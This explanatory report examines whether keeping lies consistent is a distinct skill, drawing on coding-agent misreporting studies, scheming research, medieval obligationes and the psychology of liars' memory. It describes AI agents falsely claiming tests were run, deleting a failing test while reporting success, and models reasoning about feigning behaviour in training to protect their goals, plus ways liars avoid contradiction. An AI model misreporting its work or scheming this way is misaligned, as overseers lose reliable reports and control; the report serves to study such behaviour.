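# Keeping lies consistent over long interactions, and whether it is a separate skill

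## What lie maintenance is and why it matters for AI training

Lie maintenance is the effort to keep a false account coherent and credible after the first telling, as listeners ask questions, compare it with other accounts and come across evidence. Psychologists study it in witnesses and suspects. More recently, AI researchers have begun to study it in language models, the systems behind chatbots and automated programming tools. Developers will find a model hard to supervise if they cannot rely on its account of its own conduct. Researchers have not settled whether keeping up a lie is a separate skill that develops with practice, or one of the many things that a generally able person or model can do.

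Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision, to repair a payment system and then run the full set of software tests. The agent repairs the code, skips the tests, and reports that it ran them all and that the code is ready to use. The programmer then asks how long the tests took, which of them failed, and where the log is. Because the agent never ran the tests, it can either admit this or start making up answers.

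Coding agents produce false reports of this kind in ordinary use. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a session in which Claude rebuilt a revenue-reporting workflow and checked it in several ways without running it. Claude told the user that the work was "verified end-to-end", but the workflow failed when the user ran it immediately afterwards. Claude then admitted that it had based its claim only on offline checks. Anthropic found work wrongly reported as done or verified in 16 of 886 sessions.

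Other studies found much higher or lower rates, depending on what they counted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs the final response either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) counted only flagrant or consequential overselling of success, and found it in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce.

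### How developers make a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, which includes plenty of fiction, argument and deceit. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score can come from people comparing answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. When responding, the model works from its context, which is the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any commands it has run. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and that the user may never see. OpenAI, for instance, trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning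 on these chains.

A grader that rewards confident claims of success without checking them also rewards false ones, and so can train a model to misreport. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, suggest this as one explanation for a trend in 20,574 real coding sessions. Developers objected to fewer problems per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of those problems. It accounted for 23% of them over the whole collection. Correct code is easy to score automatically, but honest reporting is harder to score. The explanation is a conjecture, since the session logs contain no information about how the models were trained.

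### Telling a lie and keeping it up

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. Belief is awkward to attribute to a language model, so this report treats a model as believing what it answers when it has no reason to deceive. If the coding agent, shown the same record of its work and with nothing to gain, answers that the tests never ran, then its report to the programmer was a lie. If it repeats its wrong answer, it made a mistake. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, cites earlier work that measures honesty in roughly this sense, as stating what one believes, separately from accuracy.

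*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, applies a related rule to coding work. If code later fails a hidden test, the agent's report is deceptive only if the agent had evidence of the problem and concealed or contradicted it. A claim to have run a check also counts as deceptive if the record shows that the check never ran. The agent in the payment-system example would count as deceptive under this rule. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a looser definition that leaves out belief. It classes output as deceptive if the output communicates the opposite of a truth available to the system and misleading a credulous recipient would help the system carry out its instructions. This definition is easier to apply to transcripts, but it can also include errors that happen to be convenient.

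Most of the false reports counted above may be errors of that sort. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours in the AI Village, a long-running community of agents. AI Digest found many self-serving falsehoods but no case in which an agent expressed an intention to lie in its chain of thought and then lied, and it declined to call the falsehoods lies. Other transcripts come closer to showing such an intention. In one of Zhang's examples, the agent noted in its private reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user in its summary that the integration tests had been converted. Halstead and Westover report that reasoning models frequently show intentional deception in their chain of thought when given certain requests beyond their abilities, and give an example from OpenAI's o3-mini.

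A lie can be told in one statement, but maintaining it requires a suitable answer to every later question that touches the same matter. It often also requires a cover story, a set of connected false statements that explains away whatever the speaker wants hidden. Claude in the Anthropic case made a false claim but didn't maintain it, giving it up when the user came back with an error message. Yang and colleagues' detailed collection of 339 disputed claims was also limited to cases where the agent admitted or corrected the claim after a user challenged it, so it cannot show how often agents defend a false report instead.

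An experiment in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) separates telling a lie from maintaining it more clearly. The researchers instructed models to deceive, then questioned them again in the same conversation. Llama 3.3 70B gave a deceptive first answer about 98% of the time. On the second query, it and Gemini 1.5 Pro deceived in fewer than 9% of cases, and only around half of those second falsehoods agreed with the first. Some other models kept their stories consistent. The models are now old and were lying on instruction, but a test that stopped after one answer would have missed how rarely Llama kept up the deception. *LH-Deception* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually consist of independent cases, whereas in a long interaction each output becomes part of the context for the next.

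Doubling down means repeating or defending a lie when asked about it, instead of admitting it. An agent can double down without maintaining the lie well. If it answers every question with "the tests ran", it has doubled down, but the programmer will probably stop believing it by the third reply.

### What a maintained lie must fit

A maintained lie has to fit the speaker's other statements. If the agent says the tests took forty minutes, it cannot also say it started them half an hour before its report. If it names two tests that failed at first, it should also be able to explain how it fixed them. One lie constrains many later answers, and the constraints grow as the conversation goes on.

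It must also fit the outside evidence, which is unusually complete for a coding agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plan and report, which the agent writes, from its log, which lists the commands it executed in order. An agent can make a false report agree with its plan through wording alone, but making it agree with the log means altering or forging a record. A forged test log would also have to match file timestamps and the actual test names. People who lie about where they spent an evening have similar trouble with card payments and phone records, though those records usually have more gaps.

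A story that has no contradictions and that no document refutes can still fail because of what the listener knows. The programmer may remember that the suite takes two hours, or that one test has been failing for weeks for reasons unrelated to the repair. They will then not believe an answer of "forty minutes, no failures", even if the log has been deleted. The liar has to estimate what the listener knows and revise that estimate during the questioning, because a question often reveals something about the person asking it. Someone who asks "Which tests failed?" may just be curious, or may have already checked.

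A truthful speaker meets all these demands with much less effort, because the statements, the evidence and the listener's correct beliefs all come from the same events. This is why questioning works as a check, and developers rely on it heavily. Tang and colleagues could see in their logs how 1,504 problems of all kinds were resolved. The agent corrected 91% of them after the developer objected and only 3% without prompting. An agent that could satisfy the developer with a convincing false explanation would remove much of the protection these objections now give.

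### Competence and propensity

Deception competence is how well a person or model deceives when it tries, which is different from deception propensity, how often it tries. An undercover police officer may sustain a false identity for a year without lying to anyone at home, while a small child lies about biscuits every day and is caught each time.

A model's competence at deception can change while its propensity to deceive stays fixed. In the text game Hoodwinked, which O'Gara used in experiments published in 2023, some players are killers who must avoid discovery by the rest. The role gives every model playing a killer the same reason to deceive. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with their crimes more often than killers controlled by smaller models. The same work says that nobody has established why later models deceive better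 than earlier ones, and that greater size, memorised examples from larger datasets and newer training methods are all possible explanations. Winning the game may also depend partly on skills other than lying.

A model's propensity to deceive can change while its competence at deceiving stays fixed. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, which covers tests the evaluation group Apollo Research ran before the model's release, reports that goals written into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, significantly influenced GPT-5's deceptive behavior, even though the weights stayed the same. Training can apparently have a similar effect. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released model schemed half as often when the test supplied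 neither a goal nor a nudge, but the rate did not change significantly when the test gave a strongly worded goal. This suggests that the later training made the model less inclined to scheme without changing its ability to do so, although the rate of scheming is at best an indirect measure of how well a model can scheme.

A developer who sees less lying after a round of training does not know whether the model has become worse at lying, less inclined to lie, or better at avoiding detection.

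### The question for AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One of its central worries is scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people who train or oversee it. A scheming model under investigation would need to maintain its lies, perhaps for months and against overseers who have its logs.

A scheming model's hidden goal need not be bad, though most discussions of scheming assume it is. The philosopher Carlsmith observes that good people sometimes scheme, so training a model to be good and training it not to scheme are distinct aims. Højmark and Newman (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions will affect later training. In their examples, it appears to be protecting goals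 that it believes its developers share. Such reasoning involves no lie by itself, but a model would need it to feign good behavior during training and so keep its goals from being changed. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, groups this case with others as "sparks of scheming", meaning pieces of the reasoning or behavior that hostile scheming would require, in models whose stated reasons are mostly well-meant.

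If a model schemes during training for goals its developers would endorse, and keeps up the necessary lies, the practice might give it a skill that could later serve bad goals. It might also have gained that skill anyway as its general capability grew, meaning the broad ability that raises a model's scores across many unrelated tasks. To find out, developers could compare two models of equal general capability, only one of which has practised benign scheming. They would give each model a harmful goal and a lie to protect, question both, and see whether the practised model maintains its lie for longer. Developers who expect a difference have a reason to remove even well-meant scheming from training. Those who expect none may still want to remove it, because practice could make the model more inclined to scheme, but they would not count on this to make the model worse at lying.

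One reason to expect a lasting skill is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the score, regardless of its purpose. A model has to remember its false statements, anticipate the next question and avoid details that someone could check, whether its story protects a patient or a thief. Most ordinary tasks exercise these abilities very little, because a model that reports truthfully can stay consistent by relying on the facts. Benign scheming would then be one of the few places where a model gets sustained practice at staying consistent without them. Goals may be easier to change than skills, since a later round of training might shift them or a new instruction might supply different ones. Højmark and Newman make the related point that the reasoning they found in GLM-5.3 could preserve misaligned goals as readily as good ones.

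If the other answer is right, the practice adds little, because a capable model learns the component skills elsewhere. Writing a long novel requires keeping invented facts straight, negotiation and teaching require a sense of what the other party knows, and large software projects require thousands of statements to agree with one another. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the ability to choose deceptive actions should grow as newer, larger models train on more data that includes examples of deception, even where the deceptive goal comes entirely from the prompt. Apollo Research asserts a similar link for scheming in the title of its comparison of models. In some scenarios, OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning about tests and training by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. If lie maintenance also develops with general capability, a model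 that never schemed in training would lie about as well as one that did, once something gave it a reason to. The danger would then depend on the model's goals and on how closely people could check its work.

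## How one false statement constrains later answers

A coding agent that falsely says it ran its tests will need more false answers once the programmer asks about them. Yudkowsky's essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) argues more generally that every event has causes and leaves effects, so someone who lies about one fact may also have to lie about the facts connected with it. Yudkowsky imagines falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach. The geologist might see at once that the rock is the wrong kind or not worn enough, and a liar who knows little about pebbles cannot guess which detail will expose the lie.

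The essay also gives the everyday case of someone who explains an absence by claiming to have been on a business trip. Asked what the trip was about, they say it involved confidential negotiations with a major client. This was meant to end the questions, but the listener is pleased that they now take part in such talks and offers to call the liar's boss to say thank you. Because that call would expose the whole story, the liar has to add that the boss is out of the office.

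Yudkowsky concedes that many lies are never discovered, but holds that people underestimate these connections and that no human can lie without risk. His pebble example turned out to be weak. In a follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he reports a geologist's comment that most driveway pebbles come from beaches anyway, so nobody could catch a person who passed one off as a beach pebble. A lie is exposed only if the evidence differs from what the truth would have left and somebody looks at it. Readers of the first essay objected that people seldom check what they hear. The business traveller, for example, gets into trouble because the listener happens to offer a phone call.

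Some lies also have few connections to anything a listener could check. One reader gave the example of an AI that falsely denies having acquired a goal of destroying humanity, and saw no way to catch the lie by checking related facts until the AI began to act on the goal. A listener can check a claim about a test run against a log the same afternoon, but there may be no such record for a claim about the speaker's own aims.

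Vagueness reduces the commitment further. "I checked the changes" could mean a full test run, a partial one, or a quick read of the code, so the agent can choose among these later, after seeing what the programmer knows. "All 412 tests passed in forty minutes" leaves it almost no choice. The vague answer is safer, but a programmer who needs to know whether the code is ready will probably ask for details.

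### The game of obligationes

Medieval logicians turned defending a falsehood into a game with rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* explains that an opponent gives a respondent a thesis to defend, usually an obvious falsehood such as "You are in Rome". The opponent then puts forward statements one at a time, and the respondent must grant or deny each, or occasionally express doubt. The respondent fails by granting and denying the same thing before the opponent calls time.

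The game flourished in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. In *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*, Read (2013) interprets it as an exercise for training students in logic, and quotes an anonymous treatise of the 1330s that compares the respondent to a liar, who needs a good memory to avoid making contrary claims. Historians know the rules but not how well anyone played, because no record of an actual disputation survives.

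Walter Burley set out the standard rules at Oxford in 1302. The respondent should accept the thesis only if it could be true, and then treat each new statement as follows:

1. Grant it if it is the thesis, or if it follows from the thesis together with the answers already given.
2. Deny it if it conflicts with the thesis together with the answers already given.
3. If it does neither, it is "irrelevant", and the respondent answers honestly, granting what is true, denying what is false and doubting what is unknown.

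"The answers already given" means every statement the respondent has granted and the opposite of every statement the respondent has denied.

Suppose the respondent is in Oxford, is not a bishop, and has accepted the thesis "You are in Rome". The opponent proposes "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop". This neither follows from the thesis nor conflicts with it, since a person in Rome may or may not be a bishop. It is therefore irrelevant, but it is true because the respondent is not in Rome, so the respondent grants it by the third rule. The opponent then proposes "You are a bishop". The thesis rules out the first half of the statement just granted, so the second half follows, and by the first rule the respondent has to grant it.

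Burley knew that the same trick works for any falsehood compatible with the thesis. The opponent proposes a statement that joins the denial of the thesis to the falsehood with "or". The respondent grants this statement because it is true, and must then grant the falsehood too. The order matters. If the opponent had started with "You are a bishop", the respondent would have denied it as irrelevant and false, and would then have had to deny "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", even though that statement is true.

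A respondent who applies Burley's rules correctly never has to contradict the thesis or an earlier answer. Read gives the argument, which comes from the philosopher Dutilh Novaes. If the answers so far are consistent, the respondent can grant a statement that follows from them, or deny one that conflicts with them, without creating a contradiction. If the statement does neither, both it and its opposite are compatible with the earlier answers, so either reply is safe. A contradiction is always the respondent's mistake, made by forgetting an answer or missing what several answers jointly imply. A liar whose story could have been true can also always find a consistent answer in principle, but has more and more answers to remember and reason from, and may have to accept strange consequences to stay consistent.

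Roger Swyneshed, writing at Oxford in the early 1330s, removed most of this burden by having the respondent compare each statement with the thesis alone and ignore the other answers. "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" is still irrelevant and true, so the respondent grants it. "You are a bishop" does not follow from the thesis, so it is irrelevant and false, and the respondent denies it. The order of the statements no longer matters, and the respondent has only the thesis to remember. As a result, the respondent has granted an "or" statement while denying both of its halves, which Swyneshed openly accepted. Read argues that the logic is sound, because granting a statement in the game is different from holding it to be true, and the respondent is in effect tracking what the thesis requires separately from what is true in the world.

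A liar could follow Swyneshed's approach by protecting the central lie and telling the truth wherever it does not directly contradict that lie. This takes little memory, and it works if the listener judges each answer separately. A listener who puts the answers together will find that they cannot all be true. Most surviving treatises kept to Burley's approach.

On one common reading, Richard Kilvington, another Oxford logician of the period, proposed that the respondent should give the answers that would be correct if the thesis were true. Someone who really was in Rome and was not a bishop would deny "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", so the trick would fail at its first step. Read thinks this reading misrepresents Kilvington's purpose, but the proposal is good advice for a liar. Burley's third rule is poor advice, because a statement can be logically irrelevant to a lie and still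 be evidence against it. Under that rule, if the opponent proposed "Everyone around you is speaking English", a respondent in Oxford would have to grant it. That does not contradict being in Rome, but nobody would believe the story afterwards. A liar's answers have to fit the causes and effects that Yudkowsky describes, as well as the logic.

However, a real liar has freedoms that the respondent lacks. The liar can usually choose a falsehood that is easy to defend. (*Elenchus* (2026), a modern dialogue system based on the game, also lets the respondent choose the position, but its aim is to examine what the person actually believes.) A liar can claim to have forgotten, whereas Burley's respondent may express doubt only where the rules call for it. A liar can also answer a different question, refuse to answer, leave, or withdraw an earlier statement as a slip of the tongue. If two statements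 clash, a third may reconcile them. For example, if tests that supposedly took forty minutes appear to have started only half an hour ago, the liar can say that the server's clock is wrong. Each repair is a new claim that the listener can question. The respondent has one advantage over the liar, because Burley required all answers to refer to a single instant, usually the start of the game, whereas a liar's listener can receive new evidence at any time.

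### Two simple models of survival

If contradictions come from mistakes, the chance of avoiding them should fall as the questions continue. Two simple models with invented risks illustrate how fast it could fall.

In the first model, every answer has the same risk p of contradicting the story, regardless of earlier answers, so the chance of giving n answers without a contradiction is (1 - p)^n. If the risk is 2% per answer, the liar has a 67% chance of giving 20 answers without a contradiction and a 36% chance of giving 50.

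The second model assigns the risk to pairs of answers, because a contradiction involves two answers. There are n(n-1)/2 pairs among n answers. If each pair independently has the same risk q of conflicting, the chance of no contradiction is (1-q)^(n(n-1)/2). The table uses q = 0.001.

| Answers given | No contradiction, p = 0.02 per answer | No contradiction, q = 0.001 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
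| 20 | 67% | 83% |
| 50 | 36% | 29% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.7% |

The pair model predicts a lower risk of contradiction in short stories and a much higher one in long stories, because each new answer has to agree with all the earlier ones. The risk is about 1.9% for the twentieth answer and about 4.8% for the fiftieth. If real lies follow this pattern, a liar will look much better at lie maintenance in a short test than in a long one.

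Neither independence assumption is realistic. An answer such as "it took a while" can hardly conflict with anything, so a vague speaker creates far fewer risky pairs than the formula counts. Repetition also reduces the number. If a liar gives 50 answers but makes only ten distinct claims and repeats them accurately, there are 45 risky pairs instead of 1,225, and the story's chance of surviving is 96% instead of 29%. A liar who keeps notes can check each new answer against the old ones, which lowers the risk and may stop it growing. One badly chosen detail, such as a wrong start time, may conflict with many later answers. For the same average risk per pair, this clustering leaves more stories intact because the conflicts are concentrated in fewer of them. The pair model also misses contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are combined. Any two of "You are in Rome", "You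 are not in Rome or you are a bishop" and "You are not a bishop" can be true together, but all three cannot.

Researchers have also applied the first model to AI agents doing ordinary tasks, where one failed step can end the attempt. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) compares a constant risk of failure to radioactive decay. If the risk is constant, according to the paper, an agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length should have an 80% chance on tasks about a third as long. Likewise, the liar in the first model has an 80% chance of surviving 11 answers and a 50% chance of surviving 34. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a geometric decline, across 10,664 runs. According to that paper, an agent that looks comfortably reliable at 8 steps can be almost certain to fail by 32.

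Other data fit a constant risk poorly. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, offered agents a choice, at each of 20 steps, between a small reward now and a larger one for waiting to the end. About 18% of the agents took the smaller reward, including 6% who took it at the very start. A constant risk with the same total would have put only about 1% there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, asked nine models factual questions and then pressed them to abandon their correct answers. An abrupt change from one prompt to the next sharply raised the risk of an error, but conversations that had already drifted a long way were less likely to fail. None of these models was defending a lie, so the results show only that the risk per answer may vary a great deal.

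Differences between liars can also create a false impression of improvement. Suppose half of a group are careful liars with a 1% risk of contradicting themselves in each answer, and half are careless liars with a 10% risk. At the first answer, the average risk is 5.5%. After 20 answers, most of the careless liars have contradicted themselves, and the average risk among those who haven't is about 2.2%, although nobody has become better at lying. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about agents. Ord had come to believe that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on, but Zhao proves that the curves behind this conclusion could also come from tasks whose risks are constant but differ from one task to another. Under certain assumptions, repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate the two explanations. For lies, this would mean questioning a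 model about the same story several times, starting afresh each time.

### When a contradiction is evidence of lying

A contradiction shows that at least one of a speaker's statements is wrong. It is evidence of lying only if liars are more likely than honest speakers to contradict themselves in that way. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the chance that a liar would produce the contradiction by the chance that an honest speaker would. Multiplying the earlier odds that the speaker is lying by this ratio gives the updated odds.

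Suppose 20 of 100 speakers are lying, and 40% of liars and 20% of honest speakers contradict themselves under questioning, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Eight liars and 16 honest speakers would contradict themselves, so the probability that a speaker who does so is lying would be 8 in 24, or 33%, up from 20%. If only 2% of honest speakers contradicted themselves, the ratio would be 20 and the probability would rise to 83%. If 40% of them did, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%, so a contradiction would not be evidence of lying.

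Honest people contradict themselves because they rebuild an event from memory each time they describe it. This has serious consequences in asylum cases. *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on legal decisions, reports that members of the Swedish Migration Board most often judged truthfulness by looking for contradictions between accounts. It also describes a study by Herlihy, Scragg and Turner of refugees who had no reason to deceive anyone. Their accounts still varied between interviews, and varied more when the delay was longer and when they had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Models can also contradict themselves after giving a correct answer. In 88 of the 140 conversations that Li and colleagues held back for testing, the model abandoned a correct answer within eight rounds of pressure. Those models are now old, but their reversals under pressure were clearly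 weak evidence of lying.

Longer questioning makes a single contradiction less informative. Suppose liars have a 2% risk of contradicting themselves in each answer, as in the first model, and honest speakers have a 1% risk. A contradiction in the first answer has a likelihood ratio of 2. After 50 answers, 64% of liars and 39% of honest speakers have contradicted themselves at least once, so the ratio drops to 1.6. A clean record becomes more informative with more answers. It means almost nothing after one answer, but after 50 it lowers the probability of lying from 20% to about 13%. A questioner learns more by counting contradictions than by only noting whether there were any.

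Whether the statement contradicts an earlier telling or outside evidence matters more than any of this. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a set of four meta-analyses covering 52 studies, found that liars were about as consistent as truth-tellers from one telling to the next (the group averages differed by 0.05 standard deviations) but much less consistent with outside evidence (a difference of 1.38). These differences can be converted into rough likelihood ratios by assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A test that flags anyone more inconsistent than 84% of honest speakers would wrongly flag the other 16%. If the test compared one telling with another, it would flag 17% of liars, a ratio of about 1.1, and a flag would raise a 20% suspicion of lying to 21%. If it compared the statement with the evidence, it would flag 65% of liars, a ratio of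 about 4, and a flag would raise the same suspicion to about 50%. The gap between liars and truth-tellers was especially wide when interviewers disclosed the evidence gradually or late, after the speaker had committed to a story.

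## How people remember and repeat their lies

Liars are about as consistent as truth-tellers from one telling to the next, even though they have more to remember. Suppose an employee takes a morning off for a job interview and tells the manager it was for a dental appointment. The employee has to remember the interview, so as not to mention it, and the details they made up about the appointment. If they told a friend at work the truth, they also have to remember who heard which story.

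Psychologists test item, source and destination memory separately. Item memory is memory for the facts themselves. Source memory is memory for where information came from, such as whether the speaker saw something or made it up. Destination memory is memory for whom the speaker told. In one experiment on all three, participants did a mock shopping task and then chose whether to lie when asked about their shopping lists. Forty-eight hours later, the liars remembered the items about as well as the truth-tellers did, but their source and destination memories were worse. They forgot which items they had lied about, thought they had lied about many they had not lied about, and did not remember whom they had lied to. Because participants chose whether to lie, the liars may also have differed from the truth-tellers in other ways. Source and destination errors can expose even a liar who remembers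 the events perfectly, because that person can still tell the wrong version to the wrong person.

A liar may not have to keep both the truth and the lie in mind all the time. *Does Lying Require More or Less Working Memory* describes experiments that estimated from brain recordings how much people held in visual working memory, the small store of what they are currently looking at or picturing. People held less when they lied about simple images than when they told the truth, possibly because they dropped the true version. They did not appear to do this with more complex images, so the finding may not extend to lies about a whole morning's events, which are more complex still.

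### From inventing an answer to recalling it

Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, describe a model of how people answer a question deceptively. It later grew into the activation-decision-construction-action theory, which *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* summarises. The theory has four steps, which in the employee's case would go roughly as follows:

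1. Activation: the manager asks "Where were you this morning?", and the question brings the job interview to mind, usually automatically. The employee also works out what the manager wants to know, which takes theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think.
2. Decision: the employee chooses whether to lie, guided by past experience and emotion. People do not always weigh this choice rationally, and in extreme situations may fall back on a rule of thumb.
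3. Construction: the employee puts together an answer that is plausible and coherent. Altering a true memory takes less effort than inventing from nothing, so a real visit to the dentist last spring might supply the waiting room and the filling.
4. Action: the employee gives the answer.

Liars have to hold back the truth while they lie. In experiments that Walczyk and colleagues review, participants reported that the truth came to mind on its own and made lying harder. People had the most trouble lying about facts they were used to stating. Deciding whether to lie added to the mental effort, and constructing a lie took more effort than telling the truth.

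Liars who have no suitable memory to alter build their lies from general knowledge of how such events usually go, and that knowledge may be wrong. Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto (2018), in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, describe people who feign mental illness and report symptoms that real patients rarely have, or rarely have together.

When someone asks a liar the same question a week later, the liar has to remember to lie and recall the earlier answer, perhaps with small adjustments for the new conversation. This takes less effort than deciding to lie and inventing an answer the first time. Keeping up a lie therefore relies more on memory than first telling it does, and a person could be good at one and poor at the other. If a question falls outside the existing story, the liar has to invent another answer and remember that too.

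### Memory for one's own lies

How well people remember a lie depends partly on how they told it. In *How you lie affects what you remember*, Vieira and Lane (2013) showed participants pictures of objects and later had them lie or tell the truth about these objects and some new ones, either by describing an object or by denying that they had seen it. In a false description, participants made up details of an object they had never seen, and in a false denial, they said they had not seen an object that they had. The study had 24 participants, according to Dean's blog post *Lying*.

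Forty-eight hours later, participants remembered falsely describing an object well, but their memory of falsely denying that they had seen one was relatively poor. Vieira (2012) reports in *The truth about lying*, a thesis with the same design, that repeatedly and truthfully denying having seen a picture also made people more likely to believe later that they had seen it. Lane's explanation, quoted by Dean, is that repetition made the object familiar and people took the familiarity as a sign that they had seen it.

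The experiment is weaker evidence that lying makes people forget the truth. Participants found it harder to remember having studied an object if they had falsely denied it than if they had truthfully described it. However, *Forgetting having denied* points out that they remembered the denied objects no worse than objects they had not talked about. Describing an object may have refreshed the memory, while denying it had no effect.

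People probably remember an elaborate invention longer than a denial because it takes more work and gives them more to remember. People generally remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Some experiments have found a larger effect when people have more freedom over what to produce, and someone describing an object that never existed has a lot of freedom. The added detail also makes the story easier to contradict. A denial is quick, and an honest "no" sounds the same as a dishonest one, so little about it would help the speaker recall later whether it was a lie.

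In the talk *The truth is not always easy to remember*, the psychologist Miri Besken (2021) described research in which people lied about general knowledge, facts of their own lives and events they had experienced. People took longer to invent lies than to tell the truth, and they later remembered the lies better, although they had expected to remember them less well. Besken added that the size of these effects may depend on the task, the kind of memory test and how motivated people are to lie.

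The advantage also depends on whether the lies are mixed with truths. In *Mixed in a world of truth and lies*, participants answered general knowledge questions either truthfully or with an invented answer, then recalled as many answers as they could. Those who gave a mixture of true and false answers recalled more of the lies than the truths. When participants gave only truths or only lies, recall was similar for both. If this extends to conversation, the employee's single lie about the dentist should stand out in memory from an otherwise honest week, but someone living under an invented identity would not have this advantage. However, recalling a list of trivia answers is very different from keeping up an identity, and the experiment did not test whether people could keep their lies consistent with one another.

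### How different lies affect later memory

Otgaar and Baker (2018), in *When lying changes memory for the truth*, proposed a framework that links the kind of lie to the memory errors the liar later makes. Battista and Otgaar (2022) explain it in *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory*, a review of 70 articles. False denial, the simplest lie, leads to forgetting. Fabrication, the most demanding, leads to false memories, in which people remember events they made up as real. Feigning amnesia can cause both. A bare "I don't remember" tends to cause forgetting, while an elaborate excuse for not remembering also produces false memories.

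Otgaar and Baker suggest that the mental effort a lie takes explains much of this pattern. They also propose more specific causes. Someone who denies an event may suppress the memory of it, and someone who feigns amnesia misses the practice that comes from talking about what happened. Someone who makes up a detail may later remember it but forget that they invented it.

The forgetting that follows denial mostly concerns the conversation in which the person lied. Researchers usually show participants a video, have some of them deny everything in an interview, and later ask them all to answer a memory test honestly. The deniers are worse than truth-tellers at remembering which details the interviewer discussed with them. Researchers have found similar effects in children, according to *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*. In *The impact of lying about a traumatic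 virtual reality experience on memory*, people who had denied everything scored 1.55 on average for remembering true details from the interview, against 2.29 for truth-tellers, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations. The difference in memory for the scene itself was about half as large, at 0.45. That smaller difference may not reflect forgetting, because the researchers could not tell whether the deniers had noticed those details of the scene.

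Keeping a secret may make the truth harder to put aside. In Lane and Wegner's account of secrecy, which Walczyk and colleagues include in their review, people keep a secret by trying not to think about it. The effort makes the secret intrude on their thoughts, so they try harder, which repeats the cycle. In four studies, Lane and Wegner found support for this cycle and evidence that keeping a secret makes it come to mind more easily than other memories. Together with the research on denial, this suggests that the employee would constantly think about the job interview but only vaguely remember what they told the manager about it.

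People who fabricate a story face the opposite risk, that they will start to believe it. Participants in one series of experiments invented accounts of events that they had said almost certainly never happened to them. One to five weeks later, about 15% believed more strongly than before that the event had happened. A person who fully believes an invented story may sound more convincing, but no longer knows which evidence to avoid.

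Later research does not fully fit the framework. In one experiment, participants watched a video, and then some distorted parts of it while others invented a completely different version. Two days later, those who had invented everything had poorer memory for the video, and those who had distorted it had poorer memory for the interview. So fabrication can also cause forgetting, and two kinds of it can affect different memories. Battista and Otgaar also question how far such findings apply to real situations. The framework is a reasonable guide to which errors to look for in a liar, but it cannot predict how long a particular lie will hold up.

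### Repeating a script and rebuilding a memory

Most people expect liars to be inconsistent. According to *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, inconsistency is the reason people most often give for disbelieving someone, and lawyers often use it to attack witnesses in court. In 1999, the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed that the opposite could be true. They called this the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis.

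Liars know people will judge them on consistency, so they prepare a story, memorise it and repeat it. When researchers asked guilty participants about their interview strategies, "stick with the story" was among the most common. Truth-tellers prepare less, perhaps because they assume others will see they are honest. They also rebuild the event from memory each time someone asks, so they may add new details or leave out earlier ones. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* notes that these additions and omissions naturally result from repeated remembering, and that either can make an investigator doubt an honest person.

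Researchers measure consistency by comparing statements detail by detail and counting what a speaker repeats, leaves out, adds or contradicts. In *Partners in crime* (Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson, 2003), ten pairs of people had lunch together and ten other pairs invented a lunch as an alibi. The researchers questioned each person separately, twice. Liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent over time, but the truth-tellers added more new details in the second interview. Lying partners also agreed with each other more than truthful partners did, because they had learned the same story, while people who really have lunch together notice different things.

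The table sets this beside other experiments on repeated statements and on pairs.

| Participants | What they described | Result |
|---|---|---|
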